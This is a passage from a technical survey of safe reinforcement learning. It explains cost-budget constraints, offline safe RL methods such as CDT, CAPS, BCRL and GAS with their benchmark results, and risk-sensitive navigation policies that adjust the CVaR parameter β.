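A cost budget can also control a filter outside the policy. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and blocks any action whose cost exceeds this threshold. The threshold becomes stricter in dense or changing traffic. If the costs are exact and an action within the threshold is always available, the total cost cannot exceed the budget. An operator could change the budget without retraining.

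This only makes sense for costs that vary by degree, such as closeness to another car. With the usual cost of 1 per unsafe step, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps gives a starting threshold of 0.025. The filter would forbid every unsafe step until about 25 steps remained, and then allow them all.

In four simple driving simulations with discrete actions, the filter reduced the collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline was the same policy without a filter, so the result does not show that the budget calculation is better than a fixed threshold. The main experiments also vary the traffic but not the budget, which is the variable that matters for adjustable safety.

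### Learning a new map from a few attempts

CCPO and Sauté RL change the limit in a familiar task, while *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) also changes the map. Its policy, SCARED, is a Transformer, a kind of network that handles long sequences. SCARED takes as input the current state, the remaining budget, and a record of its earlier episodes on the same map, including rewards and costs. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so any improvement from one episode to the next comes from the growing record.

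The aim is to maximise total return over K episodes while keeping the expected cost of each one within a budget δ. Learning a new map involves mistakes, and this formulation does not allow a costly first attempt even if later ones are careful. A separate multiplier for every episode would make training unstable, so Moeini and colleagues use one for all of them:

maximise E[Σₖ Gₖ] − λ Σₖ max(0, E[Cₖ] − δ)

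λ ← max(0, λ + η maxₖ(E[Cₖ] − δ))

Gₖ and Cₖ are the return and cost of episode k. With a budget of 10, two episodes with expected costs of 16 and 4 would cancel out in a plain sum, because one is 6 over budget and the other is 6 under. Here they incur a penalty of 6λ, and the multiplier λ keeps rising until the worst episode is within budget. Moeini and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal and within budget if training converges and the problem has no duality gap, but they do not prove that training converges.

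(Their pseudocode compares each episode's cost with a fixed δ, although the policy's input is a budget drawn at random. Taken literally, this would give the policy no reason to obey its input. The text sets the two equal, and the results suggest that the software does too.)

Two of the five test environments are continuous navigation tasks, in which a Point or Car robot must find a goal among obstacles. The robot has no lidar, so it discovers obstacles by running into them and must remember where they were. It starts at the centre of the map, and goals and obstacles are mostly near the centre in training but mostly near the edges in testing. A third environment has the same design on a 9-by-9 grid, and the other two are speed-limit tasks.

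Across 100 budgets between 10 and 50 in the continuous navigation tasks, larger budgets led to higher total returns, and the highest episode cost stayed close to the budget. The comparison method, Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD), which learns by imitating records of another algorithm's training, did not follow the budget consistently, and on the grid its return fell as the budget grew. The highest episode cost is a much stricter check than the average, but the curves average it over many maps, so individual maps may have exceeded the budget.

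The budgets in these tests all lie within the training range, which was also 10 to 50 for the navigation tasks. The tests therefore use new maps with familiar safety levels, whereas Yao and colleagues tested new levels on familiar tasks, and neither experiment tests new levels on new maps.

Much of the budget range may also have little effect once the robot knows the map. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) reran SCARED with budgets from 10 to 50 in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. After the first few episodes, its average cost was only 4.0 with the Point robot and 2.95 with the Car. Raising the budget from 20 to 50 makes no difference to a robot that uses only 4 units, so the budget probably matters most while the robot is still searching.

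SCARED can also be too cautious. On the grid with a budget near 1, its return totaled less than 10 over 50 episodes, where reaching the goal earns 1. Kwon and colleagues add a filter that estimates the future cost of each candidate action and makes the action less likely if that cost exceeds the remaining budget. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 3 keeps about 5% of its weight. With the filter, the total return at the same budget rose above 40. Averaged over all budgets, return rose by 36% for the Point robot and 10% for the Car, with almost no change in cost.

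Average cost stayed within budget except when the budget was close to zero, where a small prediction error is enough to exceed it. This failure matters because users who ask for almost no danger are likely to care most about safety. The filter also constrains only the average cost over episodes, which is weaker than SCARED's original aim of keeping each episode within budget. The accompanying theorem limits how much the safety margin can shrink in one step, given the size of the prediction errors, but does not guarantee that a whole run is safe.

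### How often the budget breaks

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, measures how often a policy exceeds its budget. It retrains Safe AD on recorded runs of a program that takes more risks in its search when its budget is larger. Drawing the budget at random for each recording, instead of always using the largest, nearly doubled the share of episodes in which the Point and Car robots reached the goal.

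They then add a multiplier that keeps changing while the robot works, as in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' state-augmented method, but only between episodes:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η (Cₖ − B)/B_max, kept between 0 and a maximum

Here B is the budget and B_max is the largest budget in the range. A higher λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. λ starts at zero, so it has no effect in the first episode, and it responds only to violations that have already happened. The cost prediction covers only the next step, so it gives little warning of a hazard several steps ahead.

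With the Car robot, the multiplier version exceeded the budget in 16% of episodes, compared with 21% for plain Safe AD, and reached the goal slightly less often. With the Point robot, both versions exceeded the budget in about 14% of episodes. Plain Safe AD's average cost with the Point robot was only 10, but the episodes that went over budget exceeded it by about 30 units on average.

A policy with a lower average cost can still break its budget more often. On a task with a running robot and a hidden speed limit, the multiplier version had a lower average cost than plain Safe AD but broke its budget in 16% of episodes, compared with 12%. On another task, the multiplier version broke the budget about half as often as plain Safe AD, but by twice as much each time. Someone choosing between two such policies would need to know whether many small violations are worse than a few large ones.

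## Policies learned from recorded data and given a new limit at test time

CCPO and Sauté RL learn by acting, so their robots enter many hazards before they learn to respect a limit. Offline learning avoids this by training the program on a fixed set of recordings, made by people or earlier programs. The program doesn't act until training is over. This suits places where practice is dangerous and records are plentiful, such as busy shipping lanes.

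A program that learns only from recorded data cannot test its estimates. If no recording shows a robot turning sharply at full speed, the program's estimate of that turn may be far too optimistic. An online learner would correct the estimate by trying the turn, but an offline learner keeps the error and may act on it once deployed. Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions, which also restricts the safety limits it can meet.

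### What the recordings can support

If every recorded run in the room goes straight through the wet patch, no policy that stays close to the recordings can meet a cost limit of 5. A detour exists, but none of the recorded runs take it.

The recordings need not contain a complete safe run. Suppose there are two wet patches in a row. Some recorded robots go round the first and drive through the second, and others do the opposite, so every run has 20 unsafe steps. If both kinds of run pass through the same spot between the patches, a program could join the safe first half of one to the safe second half of the other and have no unsafe steps. Researchers call this stitching, and methods differ in how well they do it.

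### Asking a sequence model for a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), published in 2023, trains a Transformer to predict the action taken at each step of a recording. The inputs are the current state, the last few steps, and the total reward and total cost still to come in that recording. At test time the user supplies the desired totals instead, for example a reward of 15 and a cost of 20, and the program subtracts each step's reward and cost from them as the robot moves. The user can set a new limit by changing only the starting cost total.

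Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what CDT would learn from unlimited data:

π(a | s) = π_rec(a | s) · P(target | s, a) / P(target | s)

Here π_rec is the behaviour in the recordings, and the target is the requested pair of totals. An action becomes more likely if it often preceded those totals.

The formula does not distinguish runs that were safe by luck from runs that were safe because of the route chosen. Suppose 95% of recorded robots took a slippery shortcut, which leads to 20 unsafe steps nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, and the other 5% took a detour that is always safe. The lucky shortcuts make up 9.5% of all recordings and the detours 5%, so if we ignore reward and ask for zero unsafe steps, the policy takes the shortcut about 66% of the time and averages about 12 unsafe steps.

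Bai and colleagues' theorem has the same two ingredients, chance and rare examples. It bounds the gap between the requested total and the average result by

C · ε (1/α + 2) H²

where C is a constant, H is the number of steps, ε is the largest probability that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and α is the smallest probability, over starting states, that a recorded run achieves the requested pair. The bound is zero if nothing is left to chance. Otherwise it grows quickly. With 1,000 steps, α = 0.01 and ε of one in a million, it is 102 times the constant, which says nothing useful about a limit of 25. (As printed, the inequality for cost only limits how far the cost can fall below the request. Safety needs the opposite direction, which the same argument seems to give.)

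On a running task with a speed limit, removing the highest-return runs from the training data made CDT less safe as well as slower. Its normalised cost was 0.04 with all the data, but rose to 1.64 when only the 60% of runs with the lowest returns remained, while its reward fell from 0.97 to 0.86.

CDT has two further weaknesses as an adjustable policy. It learns mainly to match the requested cost, whereas a limit is a maximum. The user must also request a reward, and the two requests can conflict. In the room with one wet patch, a cost of zero and a return of −200 is an impossible combination, because the dry route has a return of −210. CDT's training data therefore includes added impossible requests, each paired with the highest-reward recording that stays within the requested cost. This teaches the policy to give up reward before safety, but CDT still often exceeds its limit in the comparisons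 below.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GAS*, found that giving CDT, a Transformer policy, ten steps of context instead of one made little difference on Car Circle. They argue that conditioning on the past can even hinder stitching, because the policy continues whichever recorded run its recent history resembles.

### Switching between policies

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) describes CAPS, a method that trains several policies on the same recordings, each with a different balance between reward and cost. The policies share part of their network. In every state, CAPS discards the policies that don't satisfy the current cost constraint and follows the remaining policy with the highest expected reward.

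CAPS uses one policy's command unchanged, so it avoids the danger of blending a left detour with a right one. It also works as a wrapper around existing offline algorithms. However, its choice of policy depends on the accuracy of its cost predictions. If a prediction assumes that the chosen policy will stay in control, switching policies at the next state makes that prediction inexact.

Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic (CCAC), also from 2025, is closer to CCPO because it uses a single policy that takes the limit as an input. It also trains a generative model of the recorded data, conditioned on the remaining budget, and samples from it during training.

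### Affordable actions

Brahmanage and Kumar start from a question that has nothing to do with reward: how little danger could the robot get away with from here? Let m(s, a) be the lowest expected future cost, discounted by γ, after action a in state s, assuming that the robot is as careful as possible afterwards. Let m(s) be the smallest of these values over all actions. With a budget b, the affordable actions are those with

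m(s, a) ≤ b

If m(s) is within the budget, at least one action, the safest one, keeps the policy within it. The policy can choose whichever of the actions within the budget gives the most reward. BCRL (Budget-Conditioned Reachability RL) therefore needs no Lagrange multiplier, and because m doesn't depend on the policy, BCRL can learn m first and then keep it fixed.

The budget has to change as the robot incurs costs. The obvious rule is the one in Sauté RL:

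b′ = (b − c)/γ

In a deterministic environment, a policy can meet the limit by choosing only actions whose lowest future cost m(s, a) is at most the remaining budget b. This lowest cost is the cost now plus the discounted lowest cost from the next state, m(s, a) = c + γm(s′). If m(s, a) ≤ b, then m(s′) = (m(s, a) − c)/γ is at most (b − c)/γ, which is the new budget. The next state therefore always has an action that fits the new budget, and by repeating the argument, the robot stays within the limit. Conversely, every deterministic policy that meets the limit chooses only actions that fit the remaining budget.

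When transitions are random, m(s, a) includes the average of m(s′) over the possible next states. An action can therefore be within the limit on average and still lead to a state where m(s′) is above it.

Suppose a robot has a limit of 10 unsafe steps, with no discounting. Its first move takes it to a door without any unsafe steps. The door is shut half the time, and the only other way is through the wet patch, which takes 20 unsafe steps. When the door is open, the robot can go through it safely or save time by cutting across a corner of the patch, which takes 10 unsafe steps. The lowest expected number of unsafe steps after the first move is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10, so the move is within the limit.

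| At the door | Lowest remaining cost | Budget by subtraction | Corrected budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Open | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With simple subtraction, the robot still has a budget of 10 whether the door is open or shut. If the door is shut, no action is within the budget and the robot has to use 20. If it is open, the robot takes the corner, which uses 10. The average is 15, so the policy breaks its limit even though it stayed within the budget whenever it could.

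Brahmanage and Kumar's corrected update is

b′ = m(s′) + (b − m(s, a))/γ

The bracket is the slack, the part of the budget that the most careful behaviour would leave unused. The robot's new budget is this slack plus the minimum cost from the new state. In the example the slack is zero. If the door is shut, the budget rises to 20, which is enough for the patch. If it is open, the budget falls to zero, which rules out the corner. The average cost is 10, as required.

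The starting budget is the limit, plus the lowest cost from the actual starting state, minus the average lowest cost over all starting states. A robot that starts where the lowest cost is above average therefore gets a budget larger than the limit.

The proof that the average cost stays within the limit works backwards from the end of the run. If the expected cost from the next step onwards is at most b′, then the expected cost from the current step is at most c + γE[b′]. Substituting the corrected update turns this bound into c + γE[m(s′)] + b − m(s, a), which equals b because m(s, a) = c + γE[m(s′)]. The proof only requires the limit to be at least the lowest cost averaged over the starting states.

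This guarantee applies to the average across runs. In the example, half of the runs have 20 unsafe steps against a limit of 10, and the correction permits this by raising the budget after bad luck.

The rule is also stricter than it needs to be. With a limit of 15, the robot could take the corner whenever the door is open and still average 15. But the slack is only 5, so the rule doesn't allow the corner until the limit reaches 20. Brahmanage and Kumar measure how much reward this loses on a small grid, where they can compute the best possible policy. BCRL earns slightly less reward than that policy when movement is noisy, and the gap closes as the noise disappears.

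They suggest giving each of several dangers its own budget and allowing only actions that fit within every budget. This loses one of the guarantees, because the most careful action for avoiding collisions may drain the battery. Then no action fits within both budgets, even though each budget is sufficient by itself.

### From the theorem to the trained policy

BCRL learns m from recorded actions alone, using a weighted average that favours lower-cost actions. On Safety Gym tasks, examples below the current estimate get a weight of 0.7 and examples above it get 0.3, so the result lies between the lowest recorded cost and the average.

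To train the policy, the program takes a recorded step, draws a random budget large enough to cover the recorded action, and computes the next budget. The same step can serve as an example at many budgets, and the program discards no recordings. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that lead to high reward. The training examples never pair a budget with an action that exceeds it, but nothing blocks the policy from choosing such an action at test time.

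The test procedure differs from the theorem in another way. With n steps left, the program gives the policy the budget

b = (limit − cost so far)/n × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

This rule spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps and converts it to a discounted total. Chemingui and colleagues had already adjusted the budget to the time left. The rule is sensible for runs of fixed length, but the proof does not cover it because it subtracts incurred costs without correcting for luck. Good benchmark results support the method as a whole, but they support the corrected update only indirectly.

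With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the conversion turns limits of 20, 40 and 80 into starting budgets of about 2, 4 and 8. The filter has an effect at these small budgets, whereas in most of the environments nearly every recorded action fits within the budget once it reaches 15. But training draws budgets uniformly up to 100 (for a cost of at most 1 per step), so fewer than one in ten training examples has a budget in the range where the tests begin.

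BCRL's results also depend on settings chosen before training. On Point Push at level 1, changing the weight on lower-cost actions from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the normalised cost from 0.72 to 0.25 and roughly halves the reward. On Ball Run, the same change raises the cost from 0.07 to 3.79. Stopping the training of m early also matters on the first Car Circle task, where the normalised cost is 2.79 after a fifth of the training and 0.50 after all of it. Brahmanage and Kumar call the effect minor, which is true on Car Goal. They chose their settings by manual experiments and an automated search, which would be hard to do with only recordings and no simulator.

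### Results on the shared benchmark

Brahmanage and Kumar compare BCRL with other adjustable methods on all 38 DSRL tasks. Each value is an average over three random seeds and three cost limits (20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gym), with 20 test episodes. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Task | CDT | CAPS | CCAC | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | 0.69 / 1.12 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 1.88 | 0.56 / 0.70 |
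| Point Goal, level 2 | 0.59 / 1.34 | 0.34 / 0.80 | 0.41 / 3.60 | 0.38 / 0.77 |
| Point Button, level 1 | 0.53 / 1.68 | 0.04 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 4.31 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Point Button, level 2 | 0.46 / 1.57 | 0.12 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 4.82 | 0.12 / 0.81 |
| Average of 21 Safety Gym tasks | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.38 / 0.57 |

BCRL is the only one of the four with a normalised cost below 1 on all 38 tasks. On Point Goal it also earns more reward than CAPS. On Point Button, BCRL and CAPS are both safe mostly because they do very little, and their rewards are close to those of the worst recorded run. CCAC's high costs may be partly due to tuning, because its original evaluation did not cover all of these tasks and Brahmanage and Kumar had to run it themselves.

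The averages hide large differences between tasks. CDT breaks the limit on 12 of the 21 tasks, including all eight Goal and Button tasks, though its average cost of 1.06 is only slightly over the limit. That average rises to 1.26 without the five running tasks with speed limits, where CDT's cost is as low as 0.01. CAPS averages 0.76 but exceeds the limit by more than half on both Car Circle tasks.

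Each row is also an average over three limits, so a policy that ignored the limit and always had a cost of 24 would match BCRL's 0.70 on Point Goal at level 1. BCRL probably does better than that, but the data in these tables is not enough to confirm it. The tables also don't show how cost varies between episodes. BCRL's 0.79 on Point Button has a standard deviation of 2.10, and since costs cannot be negative, some of the results averaged must be nearly three times the limit or more.

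BC-Safe, a simpler method, imitates only the recordings that meet the limit and must be trained separately for each limit. Its Safety Gym averages are 0.34 for reward and 0.75 for cost, close to those of CAPS and not far from BCRL's. On these tasks, the main benefit of the adjustable methods is that one policy replaces three. BCRL has a much larger advantage on the MetaDrive driving tasks, with a reward of 0.69 against 0.18 for BC-Safe. CCAC averages a reward of −0.06 and a cost of 0.07 there, so its cars stay safe by making almost no progress.

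Brahmanage and Kumar also report results for both versions of their budget update. On Safety Gym, which they describe as random, training with simple subtraction gives averages of 0.36 and 0.65, and training with the corrected update gives 0.38 and 0.57. The correction helps, but both versions stay well within the limit. Subtraction can fail, as the door example shows, but it evidently seldom fails that way on these tasks.

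### Changing the limit

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct test of adaptation, because they report separate results for tight limits (10%, 20% and 30% of each task's maximum cost) and loose limits (70%, 80% and 90%). Unlike CDT, their method, GAS (Goal-Assisted Stitching), gives the policy achievable goals along with the user's numbers. To find these goals, it cuts the recordings into stretches of many lengths and trains two networks to estimate the best reward that the recordings achieved from a given state within a given cost, and the cost that went with it.

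The table gives averages over the eight Run and Circle tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym.

| Method | Tight limits: reward | Tight limits: cost | Loose limits: reward | Loose limits: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CAPS | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| CCAC | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

A policy that ignored the limit would have a normalised cost about 4.8 times as high under the tight limits as under the loose ones, because the limits are smaller. CDT's normalised cost is 1.5 times as high and CCAC's is twice as high, so both respond to the limit, though not enough. COptiDICE is an older method that doesn't take the limit as an input. Its normalised cost is 4.5 times as high, and it earns almost the same reward throughout.

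CDT breaks the tight limits on five of the eight tasks, and under loose limits it leaves about a quarter of its allowance unused. CAPS is safer when limits are tight but earns less reward. GAS stays within both the tight and the loose limits on every task, and uses more of the loose limits than the other methods do. Liu and colleagues raise the limit from 10% to 90% of the maximum in steps of 10 points, and CDT's violations occur mostly below 30%.

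In another experiment, the cost limit stays at 20% of the maximum and only the requested reward changes. When GAS is trained without deliberately mismatched requests and recordings, it is safe only for a narrow range of requested rewards. An operator using this version could therefore set the correct cost limit and still get an unsafe policy by requesting too much reward. The full version of GAS stays safe as the requested reward rises.

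Like all Run and Circle tasks, these barely test whether a policy can find a way between obstacles. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that GAS mostly selects good stretches from safe recordings. It does not combine parts of safe and unsafe runs into new safe routes, which the room with two patches would require.

Bai and colleagues' method, RCDT, keeps CDT's form but changes its training to give more weight to recordings with high reward and low cost, favour actions with a high estimated value, and add a cost penalty whose multiplier rises when the estimated cost exceeds a reference level. That level is fixed for each set of recordings, while the policy still receives the user's limit as a request at test time. In their tests on the same three limits, with five seeds, the Safety Gym averages improve from 0.55 and 1.09 for CDT to 0.59 and 0.95 for RCDT.

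RCDT exceeds the limit on several tasks, although its average cost of 0.95 is below it. Its cost is 1.78 on Point Goal at level 2, 1.62 on Car Goal at level 2, and more than 2 on both Car Circle tasks. Without the five speed-limit tasks, its average is 1.24. The comparison also leaves out the Button tasks, where CDT had some of its largest violations in Brahmanage and Kumar's table. Bai and colleagues report only averages over the three limits, so it is unclear whether the violations occur at 20 or at 80.

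The limit might also change during a run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, design a planner called SDGD for this case. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible stretch of trajectory remains. Producing the whole stretch at once avoids the small errors that accumulate when a model predicts one step after another. SDGD aims to draw trajectories τ in proportion to

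p_rec(τ) · 1[C(τ) ≤ l] · exp(λR(τ))

The first factor gives more weight to trajectories like the recorded ones, the second removes those whose cost C exceeds the limit l, and the third gives more weight to the remaining trajectories with a higher return R.

The model learns to denoise both with and without a stated limit, and SDGD amplifies the difference between the two results. A separate network guides the trajectory towards higher reward. Because high reward often goes with high cost in the recorded data, that network trains on reduced rewards for any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps. The robot executes only those steps before it plans again.

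SDGD meets the limit on 36 of the 38 DSRL tasks and has the highest reward among the safe methods on 21. Its formula is stricter than an expected-cost constraint because it excludes every trajectory above the limit. But the network only approximates the formula, and the count of 36 is based on average costs. Frequent replanning also reintroduces the problem that Axelrod and colleagues described, unless the limit for each new plan accounts for the cost already incurred.

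### Different results for the same method

Brahmanage and Kumar take CDT's figures from published results, while Bai and colleagues reran CDT with its authors' code and recommended settings. Both evaluate CDT at the same limits. The table again gives reward, then cost.

| Task | CDT in Brahmanage and Kumar | CDT in Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | 0.69 / 1.12 | 0.62 / 0.78 |
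| Point Goal, level 2 | 0.59 / 1.34 | 0.54 / 2.01 |
| Point Push, level 1 | 0.24 / 0.48 | 0.28 / 1.11 |
| Point Push, level 2 | 0.21 / 0.65 | 0.23 / 1.69 |
| Ball Run | 0.39 / 1.16 | 0.37 / 0.62 |

On four of these five tasks, CDT is safe in one paper and unsafe in the other. The two results for the first Point Goal task differ by 0.34, although the published standard deviation is 0.07. The Safety Gym averages, 1.06 and 1.09, are nearly identical, although they cover different sets of tasks. Agreement between averages therefore does not show that the individual results are reproducible. A difference of 0.2 or 0.3 between two methods on one task may come from the training run rather than the method.

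The choice of which policy to test can matter even more. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* trained its method, LSPC, for a million steps, tested it every 20,000 steps, and reported the best policy found. In their main comparison, Brahmanage and Kumar train LSPC for the standard length and test the final policy. On MetaDrive, its average cost is then 1.24, which counts as unsafe. They also report results under the original procedure, where LSPC has an average cost of 0.40 and a reward of 0.72, compared with BCRL's cost of 0.81 and reward of 0.69.

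Brahmanage and Kumar object that picking the best policy requires a simulator, which people learning from recorded data often lack. For those users, testing the final policy is fairer. But someone who has a simulator could reasonably prefer LSPC for driving.

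## Navigation experiments that adjust risk aversion instead of a cost limit

Other navigation experiments penalize collisions only through the reward, without the separate record of danger that a cost limit needs. The operator adjusts how much weight the policy gives to its worst outcomes. The required safety level is then a degree of risk aversion, usually the CVaR parameter β, where smaller values mean more caution.

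### Predicting the spread of returns

Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the average return that follows each action. An action that always leads to 76 points can have the same average as one that usually leads to 80 and occasionally to −120. Distributional reinforcement learning distinguishes between them by estimating how likely each return is.

Many of these methods estimate quantiles. The 0.1 quantile is the return that 10% of runs fall below. An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes a state, an action and a fraction τ as inputs, and outputs an estimate of the τ-quantile. Training compares each estimate with sampled returns and gives overestimates a weight of 1 − τ and underestimates a weight of τ. For τ = 0.1, an overestimate counts nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so the estimate settles where only a tenth of returns lie below it. The program doesn't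 have to wait for the end of a run to get a sample, because the return from one state is the next reward plus the discounted return from the state after it:

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′)

Here Z is the random return, and the equation means that both sides have the same distribution.

A risk measure turns this distribution into a score for each action. Averaging the quantiles from τ = 0 to τ = 1 gives the ordinary mean, and averaging only those from 0 to β gives the CVaR. The agent takes the action with the highest score. An operator can change β without retraining because the network already estimates the quantile at every τ. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) credits Dabney and colleagues with introducing this way of choosing actions in 2018.

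### A doorway and a detour

Suppose a robot earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses one point per second. A detour takes 30 seconds and is always safe, so its return is 70. A narrow doorway takes 20 seconds and usually gives a return of 80, but in 2% of runs the robot hits the frame and ends with a return of −120.

A run that ends in a collision scores 200 points less than a clean run through the doorway. Collisions lower the average score over all runs by 4 points. If β is at least 0.02, the worst fraction β of runs includes all the collisions, so the doorway's CVaR is 80 − 4/β.

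| β | CVaR of the doorway | CVaR of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 70 | Doorway |
| 0.5 | 72 | 70 | Doorway |
| 0.25 | 64 | 70 | Detour |
| 0.1 | 40 | 70 | Detour |

The robot switches routes at β = 0.4. More generally, it takes the doorway whenever the probability of a collision is below 0.05β. At β = 0.25, it accepts a collision probability of up to 1.25%. If the detour took 40 seconds instead of 30, it would accept up to 2.5% at the same β. No value of β corresponds to a fixed limit of 1% collisions, because the risk the robot accepts also depends on the time saved and the points lost in a collision.

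### Caution that compounds

The doorway robot makes one choice per run. Lim and Malik's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) uses small counterexamples to prove that a robot reapplying β at every step can end up with a policy that is not the best for any version of CVaR.

In one of them, restated as a navigation task, 70% of runs end immediately with one point. In the other 30%, the robot reaches a junction with no points. It can try a corridor, which gives one point 70% of the time and nothing otherwise, or give up for a certain 0.05 points. With β = 0.2, the robot gives up because the worst fifth of the corridor's outcomes are all zero. The worst fifth of all runs then earn 0.05 points each. If the robot had always tried the corridor, only 9% of all runs would have earned nothing, and the worst fifth would have averaged 0.55 points.

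The robot at the junction ignores the bad luck it has already had. To correct this, Lim and Malik give it a target that starts at the β-quantile of the whole return and shrinks with each reward, much like the remaining budget in Sauté RL. The robot picks the action that falls short of the target by the least on average. In the example, the target is 1. Trying the corridor falls short by 0.3 on average and giving up falls short by 0.95, so the robot tries the corridor.

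*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that many methods still consider only policies that depend on the current state, which is not enough to optimise the CVaR of a whole run. In the navigation experiments below, β likewise applies to the remaining return, so β = 0.1 does not mean that the robot maximises its average return over the worst tenth of trips.

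### One policy for every β

Choi and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (RC-DSAC), produces continuous driving commands, whereas the IQN picks from a list of actions. An actor network outputs the command and a critic network predicts the distribution of returns, and both take β as an input. The critic requires β because the return after an action depends on how cautiously the robot drives afterward. The actor learns to produce commands whose predicted returns have a high CVaR at the given β.

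In training, the program draws β uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode. Choi and colleagues try two ways of learning from a stored step: using the β from that episode or drawing a new one. Drawing a new β lets the program learn from the same step at many degrees of caution.

They train the robot in 500 simulated environments and test it in 50 others, with ten episodes in each. One version of the robot has a sensor with a narrow view, and the other has a sensor with sparse readings. The table gives the average number of collisions per 1,000-step episode.

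| β | Narrow sensor | Sparse sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.55 |

Changing β clearly changes the robot's behaviour without retraining, including in environments it has never seen. With the sparse sensor, collisions fall with each reduction in β, and by about two thirds in total between 1 and 0.25. With the narrow sensor, the robot collides slightly more often at 0.25 than at 0.5. This reversal may be due to chance, because the standard deviations are larger than the averages. If the standard deviations describe variation between episodes, the difference of 0.08 is at most about two standard errors over 500 episodes, and less if episodes in the same environment resemble each other.

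The large standard deviations also suggest that collisions cluster. If collisions happened independently at a steady rate of 1.15 per episode, the standard deviation would be about 1.07, which is below the average. Some episodes therefore probably have several collisions while many have none, so the averages alone do not give the share of episodes without a collision.

The sensor affects the collision rate more than β does. Even the least cautious setting with the sparse sensor has fewer collisions than any setting with the narrow one. An operator who allowed at most 0.5 collisions per episode could choose β = 0.75 for the robot with the sparse sensor, but no value in the table would be suitable for the robot with the narrow one. β sets how risk-averse the policy is, and someone has to measure the resulting collision rate for each robot and each kind of place. Choi and colleagues also ran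 the policy on a physical robot.

### The same β among more obstacles

Such calibration can become outdated as soon as the surroundings change. In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022) simulate a small drone with four laser sensors, each detecting obstacles in one direction up to four metres away. They train an IQN with a random β in each episode, then test fixed values of β in 100 random layouts with two, six and twelve obstacles. The last row of the table shows results for a version that adjusts β automatically.

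| β | Collisions, 2 obstacles | Collisions, 6 obstacles | Collisions, 12 obstacles | Flight time, 12 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 15% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| 0.25 | 10% | 17% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| 0.5 | 11% | 19% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| 0.75 | 13% | 22% | 31% | 8.6 s |
| 1 | 12% | 30% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| Automatic | 11% | 17% | 15% | 11.8 s |

If the collision probability must be at most 20%, any β meets this requirement among two obstacles. Among six, β can be at most 0.5, and among twelve it has to be 0.1. An operator who calibrated the drone among six obstacles and then flew it among twelve at β = 0.5 would get a collision probability of 28%.

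Besides slowing flights, the most cautious setting (β = 0.1) keeps many from reaching the goal. With twelve obstacles, only 59% reach it, because about a quarter run out of time.

The automatic version measures how widely the bad outcomes are spread. It takes the quantiles in the lower half of the predicted distribution and averages their squared distances from the median. When this spread grows, β falls, and when it shrinks, β rises, always staying between 0.1 and 1. (The paper presents the rule as a forecast, but it adds up the changes in spread from one step to the next. These cancel out, so β depends only on how far the spread has moved since the start of the flight.)

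With twelve obstacles, the automatic version collides about as often as the drone with β = 0.1. The difference is two flights in 100, which could easily be due to chance. But the automatic version's successful flights are 36% shorter, and 70% of its flights reach the goal. This is good evidence that caution is more useful in some parts of a flight than in others.

### Caution in unfamiliar states

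Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no fixed β works well when conditions change. Their only navigation test is a small grid where an agent must pass through a gap between pools of lava while wind sometimes turns it. They compute the best values for a light south wind, then test settings of β in steps of 0.1, with 100 episodes each. No setting fails in the original wind. The lowest failure rate occurs at β = 0.5 in a stronger south wind, and at 0.1 and 0.9 in the two new wind directions.

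Schubert and colleagues conclude that a user could not guess the right value of β, but the jumps in failure rate could be noise. In the riskiest wind, failure rates range from 34% to 49%, with an average of 44%. If β made no difference and the episodes were independent, the highest and lowest failure rates among ten settings tested 100 times each would typically differ by about 15 percentage points, which matches the observed gap. The gaps in the other winds are smaller than chance would typically produce.

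The experiments with simulated walking robots support the conclusion better. In each episode, the friction of the feet and the mass of the body vary by up to 20%. A four-legged robot does better with β = 0.25 than with 0.75, while a hopping robot does better with 0.75.

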